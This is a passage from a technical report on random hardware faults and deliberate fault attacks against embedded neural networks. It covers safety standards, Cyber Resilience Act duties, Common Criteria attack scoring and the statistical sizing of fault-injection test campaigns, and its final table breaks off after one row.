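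Most of the new material in ISO/PAS 8800 concerns problems other than random hardware faults. According to its introduction, the document deals with malfunctions by tailoring or extending clauses of ISO 26262. For insufficiencies, it develops its own model of causes and derives safety requirements from that model. It has a long clause on data sets and describes its approach to safety analysis as "focused on insufficiencies". It also says that AI in vehicles is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on processes or products. Makers have to build a safety argument for each project, and the document sets no target for the critical fault rate.

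This arrangement is reasonable, since the metrics of ISO 26262 work for a network as well as for a program. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, recommends first deciding which parts ISO 26262 still covers unchanged and which need tailoring under ISO/PAS 8800. The battery's memory chip would fall into the first group and the model into the second. The chip's engineers and the model's developers have to cooperate to calculate the FIT figure, because the engineers know how often bits flip and the developers can find out how many flips ruin the estimate.

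ISO lists the document as due for revision. ISO's *New work items* (2026) records a February proposal for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts, which suggests that ISO intends to split the document into parts.

### General guidance on AI in safety functions

TR 5469, which applies to all industries, addresses hardware faults in the model directly, though briefly. It says reliable hardware matters as much for AI as for other systems, and refers to existing standards for lists of fault models. It suggests testing by injecting faults into individual weights to represent hardware faults. It also mentions fault-aware training, in which developers simulate the expected errors while the network learns.

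The report says that research has shown the vulnerability of deep neural networks to soft errors to be low, which could mislead a maker. The statement is fair for random flips in most 8-bit weights, but it doesn't give a figure. In the worked example, 0.1 and 1 per cent are both low, but only one of them passes. Injecting faults only into weights would also miss the sensitive 32-bit biases of a quantised network, and a simulation would miss crashes.

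The report's design advice is more useful. It recommends building a system that tolerates a failure of the AI rather than relying only on improving the AI, and describes three architectures: a conventional back-up that takes over, a supervisor that keeps the output within safe limits, and several networks whose outputs are compared or combined. It also says that redundant networks can run on different hardware. Separate hardware is important for hardware faults because a supervisor that shares a processor and memory with the network may fail with it.

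TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will. According to DIN, Part 1 contains the requirements and is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards. The series also covers, in general terms, how security threats can affect safety, according to BSI. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. The published scope includes risk factors, methods and architectures but does not single out memory faults. Since the existing standards will continue to apply alongside it, they will probably still govern how failure rates are calculated.

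### Aircraft

Aviation rules also link the tolerable failure rate to severity. For large aeroplanes, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats a catastrophic failure as acceptable only if it is expected less than once in a billion flight hours, or 1 FIT in the units used for cars. The limit for a hazardous failure, one step less severe, is once in ten million flight hours. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If one flipped bias could make a network crash an aircraft, and no other safeguard would prevent the crash, the design would be unacceptable however low its critical fault rate.

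Bit flips are also more frequent at altitude, because neutrons are roughly 300 times as common at cruising height as at sea level. If the 500 FIT per megabit in the worked example applied at sea level, the same memory would have about 1.2 million flips per billion flight hours at cruising height. If 0.1 per cent of those flips were critical, the critical fault rate would be 1,200 FIT.

Work on certifying machine learning for aircraft has mostly not addressed random hardware faults. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), of Airbus and the University of Toulouse, left fault tolerance to the system level. They expected the regulations to remain unchanged for models that stop learning before installation, but found gaps in the industry standards for software. For instance, developers cannot fully specify what a runway looks like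 or trace each weight to a requirement. Tambon and colleagues also excluded hardware from their review of 217 papers on certifying machine learning, reasoning that the root cause of a hardware error is not necessarily the learning system.

EASA's AI guidance follows the same division. Its concept papers, the first of which covered systems that assist humans, and its November 2025 regulatory proposal mainly cover data, training, verification, explanations and the human operator's role. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE (G-34/WG-114) set out to write a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. It covers how developers specify, train and verify a model, while the chip that runs the model remains subject to DO-254, the existing standard for airborne electronics.

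Leaving fault tolerance to the system level makes sense when the system contains independent channels, as airliners' flight controls do. But the engineers at that level still need to know how the network fails. Another channel can easily replace one that stops, but it is much harder to recognise a channel that keeps producing plausible but wrong runway positions. Only fault tests on the network can show how often each kind of failure occurs.

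### Machines and medical devices

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires that a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. It makes no exception for machine learning, so if a neural network decides when a robot arm stops, a flipped bit in one of its weights must not keep the arm moving towards a worker. The AI requirements that the Commission has to add by August 2028 will supplement this duty.

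Machine builders usually demonstrate compliance through ISO 13849-1, which uses performance levels instead of ASILs. The highest, level e, allows between 10 and 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. The 40 FIT from the worked example would fall within that range, although it is too high for an ASIL D function in a car. However, ISO 13849-1 also sets requirements for the control system's structure and diagnostic coverage, which an unprotected memory would be unlikely to meet at level e.

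Medical device rules rely less on failure rates. Under Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a device with programmable electronics must have means to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risks from a single fault. Under IEC 60601-1, the basic standard for electrical medical equipment, the maker similarly assumes a single fault and examines whether the patient is still safe.

For a network, asking what happens after any single fault is stricter than limiting the average failure rate. Suppose that an insulin pump's model occupies 8 megabits and that only ten of its roughly eight million bits could cause an overdose if flipped. At 500 FIT per megabit, random flips would hit one of those ten bits about once in 200 billion hours. A car engineer would accept that rate, but a medical assessor who treats each flip as a possible single fault could ask what protects the patient if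 one of those bits flips. The maker could answer that the probability is negligible, which the medical rules allow in some circumstances, or install a separate limit on the dose. Either way, it would first have to find the ten bits, and a random test of a few thousand flips would almost certainly miss them.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit. It focuses on the data, how the maker developed and validated the model, how the model performs in different groups of patients, and monitoring after sale. Separate guidance on planned changes lets a maker describe future updates in advance so that each one does not need a new application. Neither sets out a test for corrupted parameters. Makers have to identify hardware faults themselves as part of the general risk analysis. An approved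 update may also change how well the model resists faults, even if its accuracy stays the same.

### Why a failure rate cannot describe an attack

All these calculations assume that faults occur independently of their consequences. Geissler and colleagues explicitly treat the probability of a soft error as a constant property of the system in their safety case. This assumption is sound for cosmic rays but not for attackers, who choose the device, the moment and the bit, and can try again after a failed attempt.

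For the insulin pump, 200 billion hours is how long it would take for a random fault to hit one of the ten bits. The figure doesn't measure how long a person with a copy of the model and suitable equipment would need to hit one deliberately. Error correction that handles 99 per cent of random flips may likewise give little protection against someone who can cause the other 1 per cent on purpose.

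Kučerák and colleagues aimed single electromagnetic pulses at the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial accelerator for neural networks. At the most sensitive positions, 18 to 31 per cent of pulses left an image classifier with an accuracy below 5 per cent until somebody reloaded the model. They warn against using these results to predict the soft error rate in use, because no natural source delivers such pulses to the same few millimetres of a chip. A FIT figure is also unsuitable for predicting how often such pulses will cause a failure.

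Safety rules have begun to mention attackers but do not provide a way to measure resistance to them. TR 5469 notes that model parameters are vulnerable to random and intentional disturbances, and the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" where appropriate to the risks. A precise FIT figure for an industrial robot does not show that the robot meets this requirement.

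## How product security schemes assess fault attacks

Security evaluators rate a product by the effort needed to attack it, not by a failure rate. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to guard against attacks. Laboratories can score the effort an attack takes using the Common Criteria, an older evaluation method long applied to smartcards, where the main thing to protect is usually a secret key. The method is harder to apply to a neural network, which can lose accuracy gradually.

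### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, applies to hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. The CRA covers products whether or not they are high-risk, so it applies to a networked kitchen radio with a speech-command model as well as a face-recognition camera. It also covers components sold separately, such as microcontrollers. Medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation products are exempt because they have their own rules.

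The essential requirements in Annex I include protecting the integrity of stored, transmitted and processed data, commands, programs and configuration against manipulation that the user has not authorised, and reporting corruption. Flipping a bit in a model's stored bias manipulates data, and making the processor skip an instruction interferes with a program. For a model, the duty to report corruption is harder to meet, because a network with a wrong bias usually still produces plausible answers. The device therefore needs a separate check to detect the change.

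The CRA also requires makers to limit attack surfaces, "including external interfaces", and to reduce the impact of incidents. An open debugging port on a camera's circuit board is clearly an external interface, while a chip's plastic package is not one in the usual sense, although an electromagnetic pulse can pass through it. The word "including" means the requirement could cover such physical routes, but the CRA does not mention fault injection.

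How far these duties go depends on the maker's risk assessment, which must consider the product's purpose, its surroundings, the assets to protect and how long people will use it. The maker of a vibration sensor for a locked plant room can argue that attackers will not get near the chip. That argument is much weaker for a camera at a public entrance. A maker who decides that a requirement does not apply must justify this in the technical documentation.

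Products must also be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. The CRA calls a vulnerability exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The sensitivity of 32-bit biases is now public knowledge, but that alone does not make every quantised model unlawful. A maker could reasonably call the weakness impractical to exploit in a cheap radio if an attacker would have to remove the chip and work on it for weeks in a laboratory, but could hardly make that argument for a security camera if a pulse from outside the housing were enough to blind it.

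### Dates, standards and the link to the AI Act

Most of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). They require makers to notify authorities of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those in products sold before December 2027. A maker that learned criminals were disabling its cameras with fault attacks would already have to report it.

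Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI product covered by both laws satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if the product meets the CRA's essential requirements, the maker's processes for handling vulnerabilities also meet them, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. Because of the last condition, a maker cannot rely on a general security file that ignores weaknesses specific to AI.

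The AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies to such a product. However, the CRA sets stricter procedures for products it lists as "important" or "critical". If a high-risk product is on one of these lists and the AI Act would let its maker do the whole assessment alone, the CRA's procedure can apply to the cybersecurity part. An outside body may then examine the product's security, while only the maker examines its robustness to random faults.

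The first standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) came out on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets generic principles for managing cybersecurity from design to decommissioning, and more than 30 others are in preparation. In October, the compliance consultancy IBF Solutions had reported that the principles (EN 40000-1-2) and a vocabulary (EN 40000-1-1) had passed the formal vote.

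Detailed requirements will come from standards for particular products. ETSI released final drafts of 17 of these standards on 13 August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). They cover products such as home security systems, connected toys and wearables, all of which may contain embedded models. Comment periods closed between mid-September and mid-November, and ETSI expected the final versions by December. Delays would matter for home security cameras, which are listed as important products. Makers can assess these cameras themselves only if they fully apply a harmonised standard or an accepted equivalent. Otherwise they need a notified body.

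### A Common Criteria evaluation from start to verdict

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, an independent laboratory examines a product's security. The EUCC is the EU's certification scheme based on that standard.

The maker first writes a security target, which the European Union (2025) defines as a claim of security requirements for a specific product. The document specifies which hardware and software the laboratory will evaluate. It lists the assets, such as a secret key and the program that uses it, and the threats, such as someone disturbing the chip to extract the key. It also states assumptions about the product's surroundings, for instance that the factory loads the key in a secure room. Many makers start from a protection profile, a template for a whole category of products.

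The value of a certificate depends on which threats the evaluation covers. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) studied a processor design that attaches limits and permissions to every memory reference so that faulty software cannot reach beyond its own data. The design's specification excludes physical attacks. In an emulator, Schreyer carried out four kinds of attack that the design normally blocks, and each needed only one or two precisely placed faults. These counts are lower bounds, because faults are easier to place precisely in an emulator than on a real chip. The design still protects against software attacks, but a buyer who overlooked the exclusion would overestimate its protection. Buyers could make the same mistake with a certified product whose security target leaves out fault injection.

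The next step is vulnerability analysis, which the Common Criteria call AVA_VAN. The European Union adopted all five of its levels for the EUCC. At AVA_VAN.1 the laboratory surveys known vulnerabilities, and at AVA_VAN.5 it searches methodically for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could use. In *On Certifying PQC Implementations at "High" Assurance Level*, Saarinen (2025) notes that the EUCC counts AVA_VAN.3 and above as "high" assurance, and quotes the scheme's requirement that evaluators have experience with fault injection.

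The laboratory then tries the most promising attacks in a penetration test. For the payment chip, evaluators might disturb an encryption and compare the correct and faulty results to see whether the difference reveals the key. They might also try to make the chip skip a password check. They score each successful attack by the effort it takes. If the easiest one takes less effort than the claimed level requires, the product fails, and the maker has to improve it or claim a lower level. The laboratory records its findings and verdicts in an evaluation technical report, and the certification body bases its decision on that report.

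### Scoring a laser attack

The score is called the attack potential. According to ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), its purpose is to express the total effort of a successful attack. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. Evaluators add up points for six factors:

- elapsed time, from hours to months;
- expertise, from a layperson to a team of experts in different fields;
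- knowledge of the product, from public manuals to closely guarded design documents;
- access, measured by how many samples the attacker needs;
- equipment, from ordinary tools to machines built for the purpose;
- open samples, meaning chips on which the attacker can run test programs or use known secrets while preparing the attack.

Evaluators score each factor once for identification, which means finding the attack and writing down how to do it, and once for exploitation, which means repeating it on another device with those instructions. The same effort can be worth different points in the two phases. Saarinen gives an example calculated from the tables for smartcards and similar devices. Saarinen does not name the attack, but the entries could describe a laser attack on a microcontroller if the laser bench counts as specialised equipment.

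| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a week: 2 | Under a month: 6 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 samples: 0 | Fewer than 10 samples: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

The total is 28 points. In Saarinen's summary, 16 to 20 points correspond to AVA_VAN.2, 21 to 24 to AVA_VAN.3, 25 to 30 to AVA_VAN.4, and 31 or more to AVA_VAN.5. If this were the easiest successful attack, the chip could pass at AVA_VAN.4 but not at AVA_VAN.5. ENISA has since issued its own version of the tables, which a laboratory would now use to assign the points.

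Even with the same laser and the same required skill, small changes in the circumstances can lower the result by a level or more. If public manuals contained everything the attacker needed to know, the total would lose the four points for sensitive knowledge and fall to 24, enough only for AVA_VAN.3. If the attacker could also repeat the attack so quickly that elapsed time earned no points in that phase, the total would be 18, which corresponds to AVA_VAN.2.

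Scoring the two phases separately also shows who could carry out the attack. The 14 points for identification cover work that one person can do once and then publish. Other attackers then need only the exploitation phase, which in the example still takes an expert, a laser bench and up to a month. A maker of cheap cameras might accept that risk even with the method public, because few people would spend a month on one camera. An attack that took years to find but minutes to repeat would be much worse for that maker, even if its total score were higher.

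### SESIP and the standards for ordinary chips

A full Common Criteria evaluation at a high level is expensive for a chip that costs a few euros. SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, is a lighter method for the chips and basic software of connected devices. It keeps the main Common Criteria ideas, including the AVA_VAN levels, but uses a ready-made catalogue of security functions and makes it easier for the device maker to reuse the chip maker's results. The PSA Certified scheme for connected chips uses a SESIP profile for its Level 3. Saarinen puts the vulnerability analysis in this profile at 35 person-days at AVA_VAN.3. PSA Certified (2025) has its own guide to attack methods, with instructions for computing a score.

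Thirty-five person-days is little time for physical attacks, so the laboratory has to concentrate on the most valuable targets. The profile directs the work at the root of trust, the small protected part of a chip that holds keys and checks the firmware. A neural network normally runs outside it, in the same memory as the rest of the application. The laboratory may therefore learn a great deal about how well the chip protects its keys but almost nothing about faults in the model.

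The CRA's draft standards for chips use the same scale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) uses AVA_VAN levels to distinguish tamper-resistant chips from secure elements, the chips used for payment and identity credentials. An ordinary microcontroller counts as "important" only if it has security functions, such as encryption or secure key storage, meant to protect other products, networks or services.

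| Type of chip | Status under the CRA | Draft standard | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller with security functions | Important, class I | prEN 50765 | AVA_VAN.1 or no claim |
| Tamper-resistant microcontroller | Important, class II | prEN 50766 | AVA_VAN.2 to AVA_VAN.3 |
| Secure element or smartcard | Critical | prEN 50764 | AVA_VAN.4 to AVA_VAN.5 |

The public enquiry on all three drafts closed on 10 April 2026. The first two are listed for publication on 10 February 2027, ten months before the CRA's main duties begin.

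CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026), the draft of prEN 50766, assigns AVA_VAN.2 to attackers who work only remotely and AVA_VAN.3 to those with physical access. A camera maker concerned about electromagnetic pulses should therefore look for a chip evaluated at AVA_VAN.3. For each security requirement, the draft combines a document review, functional tests and, where relevant, resistance testing, in which the assessor tries to defeat the protection and the chip passes only if these attempts fail. An annex analyses how far existing SESIP profiles can support the assessment. A SESIP certificate alone does not give a presumption of conformity, because under the CRA only certificates from European schemes such as the EUCC have that effect.

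CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) sets inconsistent requirements for devices that attackers can physically access. One clause requires chips with medium tamper resistance, a category defined only in the companion draft. Another, on the device's users and attackers, requires only low tamper resistance, which corresponds to AVA_VAN.1. Under the second clause, a camera at a public entrance could use a chip that no laboratory has tested against a capable physical attacker. The final text needs to resolve this inconsistency because many embedded models run on ordinary microcontrollers with security functions.

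### When the asset is a neural network

An evaluator who attacks a payment chip can tell whether the attack worked by checking whether the key leaked or the chip skipped the password check. Success is less clear-cut for a face-recognition model, where a fault may raise the share of missed faces from 2 to 3 per cent, raise it to 60 per cent, or affect only one person on the list. Somebody must decide which of these outcomes counts as success before the evaluator can score an attack.

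The definition of a successful attack can change the result. Suppose a laboratory finds two attacks on a camera (the scores are invented). A crude disturbance of the power supply scores 17 points and raises the share of missed faces from 2 to 5 per cent. A precise laser attack scores 28 points and makes the camera miss one chosen person. If success means raising the share of missed faces by more than one percentage point, the easiest successful attack scores 17 points and the camera reaches only AVA_VAN.2. If success means making the camera miss a chosen person, the crude attack does not count and the camera reaches AVA_VAN.4. Both definitions are defensible, but a certificate that gave only the level would not show which one the laboratory had used.

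The definition should therefore be in the security target before testing starts. It should refer to the model's outputs rather than the number of flipped bits, because most flips change nothing and a few can ruin the model. This fits ENISA's guidance that the score should apply to the operational behaviour of the device. Using outputs also means the laboratory needs labelled test data and the model's normal error rate, neither of which a smartcard evaluation requires.

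The timing of a fault also matters differently for keys and models. An attacker trying to steal a key can fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, because the key remains useful after the attack. Someone who wants to walk past a camera needs the model to be wrong at that moment. If the fault lasts only until the device reloads its weights, the attacker has to return with the equipment each time, which makes the exploitation phase harder. A fault that permanently changes the model in flash avoids this difficulty. The security target should state how long the wrong behaviour has to last for an attack to count.

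An evaluator should give points for knowledge of the product only if the easiest attack depends on secret information. Keeping the weights secret may not earn any points, because the attack by Abumandour and colleagues did not need them and many products use published architectures. Open samples will often earn no points either, since anyone can buy the same microcontroller, load a similar model and practise.

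For these reasons, a score of 24 for stealing a key and a score of 24 for corrupting a model do not represent comparable risks. The scale can still rank attacks on the same model under the same definition of success. Evaluators can use it to check, for instance, whether a new protective measure forces the attacker to switch from a cheap pulse generator to a laser.

### What a chip certificate leaves out

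A certificate covers only what the security target describes. CEN/CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a presentation on smartcards and secure elements, notes that the evaluated target may be only part of the product, so a product with an EUCC certificate can still fail to meet some CRA requirements. Under the CRA, a certified product is presumed to conform only to the requirements its certificate covers.

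The certificate for a camera's microcontroller may cover secure start-up, key storage and encryption. The device maker adds the neural network later, and often replaces it with each update. If the maker puts the weights in ordinary flash, the tests of the chip's secure storage do not apply to them. The processor must copy even securely stored weights into working memory to use them, and the certified protection may not extend there. Chip makers also attach security guidance to their certificates, and a device maker who does not follow it cannot rely on the evaluation.

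Under the implementing regulation, a device does not become an important product just because it contains an important component, but its maker must still evaluate the security of the whole device. The regulation gives the example of a news app with an embedded browser, whose maker must show that the whole app meets the requirements. The maker of a camera with a certified chip must likewise show that the whole camera meets them, including the chip and the model.

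For smartcards, one laboratory evaluates the chip, and a later evaluation of the application reuses its results and examines how the chip and application work together. CEN's *prEN 18330* follows this pattern, adding requirements for applications to the chip platform requirements in prEN 50764. Embedded models could be evaluated in a similar way, with the network treated as the application. The chip's laboratory would report which faults can get past the hardware protection, and the second evaluation would measure how those faults affect the model's answers.

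Such an evaluation would need to name the model as an asset. The definitions in prEN 50766 allow this, since an asset can be any data, code or function that needs protection, and "user data" includes data that belongs to the device maker. The draft's list of incidents includes the manipulation of user data and changes to the device's behaviour, and a flipped bias could cause both. But its security requirements concern functions the chip offers, such as secure storage and isolation, not the accuracy of a network that uses them.

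PP-0084, the usual protection profile for security chips, also protects user data and embedded software in general terms, without singling out neural networks. It is unclear whether a more specialised profile or a pilot certification names model parameters as an asset. A maker who wants the parameters covered can write a security target that is not based on a profile and list the stored parameters, the working copies and the inference code as assets. For the face-recognition camera, the target could count an attack as successful if it makes the device miss an enrolled person in more than one of ten attempts without raising an alarm.

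## Designing and sizing a simulated fault campaign

The failure-rate calculation for a car's memory and the security target for a camera both need evidence of how faults affect the model. A maker can gather much of this evidence on an ordinary computer through a fault campaign, in which a tester injects faults into a copy of the model one after another and counts the outcomes. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of simulation as less accurate than radiation tests or detailed circuit models. But simulation needs neither the finished chip nor a particle beam, so a maker can start while the design can still change.

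### Choosing the faults

A campaign's results apply only to the kinds of fault the tester injected. The tester therefore begins with a fault model, which specifies which parts can fail, how they fail, how many fail at once and for how long. *TinyML Security* (2024), a paper on attacks against machine learning in very small devices, lists faults such as bit flips, bits forced to 0 or 1, random bytes, stuck bits and skipped instructions.

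| Faulty part | Typical fault | Duration | What the tester picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights, biases and scales | Flipped or stuck bit | Until something rewrites the memory, or permanently | A bit |
| Activations in SRAM | Flipped bit | Usually one inference | A bit, an input and a moment |
| Processor registers | Flipped bit | Often a few clock cycles | A bit and a clock cycle |
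| Instructions | Skipped or altered instruction | One execution, or longer if the stored code changed | An instruction and a moment |

The fault model also determines how many different faults are possible. The speech-command network DS-CNN has roughly 195,000 parameter bits, so about 195,000 single-bit flips are possible. There are twice as many stuck-bit faults, because each bit can stick at 0 or at 1. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* that for faults that last only briefly, the tester must also count every moment at which they could occur.

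Bires and colleagues follow the usual practice of flipping one bit at a time, and explain that simulating realistic multi-bit faults would require detailed hardware data. A maker who buys a microcontroller can ask the chip's manufacturer which bits are physically adjacent and how often one particle flips several of them. The tester can then add a second campaign that flips clusters of adjacent bits. If this information is unavailable, the report should state that the result covers only single-bit flips.

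### Testing the model that ships

The tester should inject faults into the quantised program that will run in the product, not the trained floating-point model. Conversion for the chip merges some parameters, changes the number formats and creates new values such as scales and 32-bit biases. A campaign on the floating-point model would mostly measure the effects of exponent flips, which cannot happen in an 8-bit weight.

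Even two quantised versions of one network can store their biases at different bit widths. In their study of activation functions, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues simulated bit flips in a TensorFlow Lite version, whose 32-bit biases are sensitive to such faults, but the version they ran on a chip came from AMD's tool and had 8-bit biases. The simulated error rates therefore reflect a weakness that the deployed network probably does not have. A maker who simulated 8-bit biases and shipped 32-bit ones would miss the most dangerous bits in the product.

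*SPINE*, the tool that injects bit flips into a program on a real microcontroller, avoids this problem. Guimarães and colleagues compile the inference program and map its memory, linking each address in the weight region to a layer. The tester can then flip a bit in the actual program and still know which layer it belongs to. A full campaign would need a similar map for the biases, scales and code.

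### Inputs and outcomes

The tester chooses a fixed set of inputs and runs the program on them without any fault. These outputs, often called the golden outputs, are the reference for every later run. After each injection, the tester runs the same inputs, compares the results with the reference and restores the original memory. The tester occasionally repeats the fault-free run to check that the restoration works.

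The inputs should cover the product's normal use, including difficult cases in which two answers have nearly equal scores, because small errors change those answers most easily. There should also be enough inputs to reveal faults that affect only a few of them. If a flipped weight changes the answer for one image in 20, a test with ten random images has a 60 per cent chance of missing the fault, while with 300 images the chance is negligible.

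A tester can run the whole input set with each corrupted weight, because the weight is the same for every input. Activations change with the input, so each activation injection in *TreeFI* uses a particular combination of input and location.

For a heart monitor, the tester might sort the outcomes as follows:

- masked: all outputs are identical to the fault-free ones;
- tolerable: some scores change, but the results stay within limits that the maker set beforehand;
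- critical: the results exceed those limits, for example because the monitor misses a dangerous heart rhythm;
- crash or hang: the program stops, restarts or exceeds a time limit.

Crashes and hangs need a separate outcome class because their effect depends on the rest of the product. For example, a monitor may be safe if it restarts within a second, but it is unsafe if it freezes on its last reading.

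Rates from different studies are often not comparable, because researchers define a critical fault differently. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues counted every pixel that changed class in their road scenes. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, checked whether an image classifier's top answer was correct. They describe their failure rate in one place as the percentage of wrong predictions and in another as the percentage of faults that lead to wrong predictions. If every fault caused the classifier to mislabel exactly one image in a hundred, the rate would be 1 per cent by the first definition and 100 per cent by the second. For a weight error that persists in a device, the share of faults is usually the more useful figure, provided that the maker has defined how many wrong answers make a fault critical.

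### What the tools can reach

Bires and colleagues name Ares, TensorFI, PyTorchFI and MRFI as common software tools. These tools can change a model's weights, activations and intermediate results inside a machine learning framework. They do not simulate the compiled program, so they cannot show what happens if the processor skips an instruction. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues extended TensorFI2, a later version of TensorFI, to handle quantised TensorFlow Lite models, and published their code.

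| Method | What it can reach | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Framework tools such as PyTorchFI | Weights, activations, intermediate results | No compiled program, registers or crashes |
| Debugger on the device, as in *SPINE* | Memory of the real program, including crashes | Slower, and needs a board |
| Emulator of the processor | Memory, registers and instructions | Only as accurate as its model of the chip |
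| Simulation of the circuit design | Any register in any clock cycle | Very slow, and needs the chip's design files |

Chip designers use circuit simulation for safety calculations under ISO 26262. The industry paper *Whose Fault Is It* describes how they pick random pairs of a signal and a clock cycle, analyse the effect of a fault at each, and report the resulting rates with an error margin. Some research groups instead load the circuit into an FPGA, a chip with configurable logic, which runs much faster than a simulation. Kučerák and colleagues warn that fault rates from FPGAs do not carry over directly to finished chips, because faults enter the two in different ways.

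A device maker without the chip's design files can still combine two methods. Injecting faults through the machine-learning framework is fast enough to test hundreds of thousands of bit flips in the model's parameters. The tester can then repeat a few thousand of those flips on the compiled program, including all the types that proved critical, and add faults in registers and instructions. If the two methods classify the same flip differently, the simulation may contain a mistake.

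### The sample-size formula

Testing every possible fault takes a long time even for a small network. Ruospo and colleagues (2023) did so for ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 268,000 parameters. It took them 37 days to inject all 17.2 million possible stuck-bit faults in its 32-bit weights and run 10,000 images for each fault.

Most testers therefore inject a random sample. They usually calculate its size with a formula that Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, proposed for integrated circuits:

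n = N / [ 1 + e² (N − 1) / ( t² p (1 − p) ) ]

- n is the number of faults to inject.
- N is the number of possible faults under the fault model.
- e is the margin of error, the largest acceptable difference between the measured rate and the true one. A margin of one percentage point is 0.01.
- t depends on the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95 per cent, 2.58 for 99 per cent and 3.29 for 99.9 per cent.
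- p is the expected share of critical faults. A tester who has no estimate uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

For a margin of one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence, t² p (1 − p) / e² is 2.58² × 0.25 / 0.01², or about 16,640. The formula gives nearly this number whenever N is much larger. ResNet-20 needs 16,625 injections, and MobileNetV2, which has eight times as many possible faults, needs 16,639. The precision of an opinion poll likewise depends mainly on the number of people surveyed and hardly at all on the country's population.

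A margin of one percentage point is often too wide for a safety decision. In the earlier example of a car's weight memory, a critical fault rate of 0.1 per cent met the target and 1 per cent missed it. Ruospo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the measured rate is 0.16 per cent and the margin is five points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.16 per cent. For ResNet-20, reducing the margin to 0.1 points raises the sample to 1.5 million injections, and a margin of 0.01 points requires 15.6 million, or 91 per cent of all possible faults.

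These large numbers result partly from setting p to 0.5, although the true rate for ResNet-20 was 1.16 per cent. In their later paper, Ruospo and colleagues start with a small sample, use the measured rate as the new p and calculate how many more injections they need. In one example, 670 injections gave a rate of 1.32 per cent with a margin of 1.14 percentage points, and 206 more brought the margin below one point. For a margin of 0.1 points, they needed about 70,000 injections on average instead of 1.5 million.

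### Why small tensors need their own sample

The formula gives a margin of error for the network as a whole, but testers often use the same sample to compare layers or bit positions. The 2023 study by Ruospo and colleagues shows that the sample is too small for this. Only 27 of the 16,625 injections for ResNet-20 would fall in the first layer. The average margin for a single layer was 1.57 percentage points for ResNet-20 and 3.28 for MobileNetV2, instead of the intended 1 point.

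Quantised models are an extreme case, because Abumandour and colleagues found up to 99.8 per cent of a network's parameter bits in 8-bit tensors, while nearly all the sensitive bits are in the remaining 32-bit ones. In a random sample of 16,600 flips, only about 33 would reach the 32-bit tensors of such a model. Suppose that 0.01 per cent of flips in the 8-bit weights are critical, and 60 per cent of those in the 32-bit tensors. These rates are assumptions, but they reflect the measured contrast. The critical fault rate of the whole model is then

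0.998 × 0.0001 + 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0012 = 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

The small tensors account for 0.0012 of the overall critical fault rate of 0.0013, or about 92 per cent, but the tester has made only 33 injections into them. If the model has 20 bias tensors, that is an average of fewer than two each. A tester who injects faults only into the weights, as many studies do, would measure 0.01 per cent and underestimate the overall rate by a factor of 13.

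The remedy is to divide the possible faults into groups, called strata, and take a separate random sample from each. If group h contains a share Wₕ of all possible faults and the tester measures the rate pₕ with nₕ injections, the rate for the whole model and its margin are

p = Σ Wₕ pₕ

margin = t × √[ Σ Wₕ² pₕ (1 − pₕ) / nₕ ]

The margin shrinks most if the tester spends the injections where they remove the most uncertainty. For a fixed total, the best choice makes nₕ proportional to Wₕ √[ pₕ (1 − pₕ) ], so a group gets more injections if it is large or if its outcomes vary a lot. Applied to the assumed rates, the formulas give these results at 99 per cent confidence:

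| Plan for 16,600 injections | In 8-bit weights | In 32-bit tensors | Margin for the whole model | Margin for the 32-bit tensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 16,567 | 33 | 0.07 points | 22 points |
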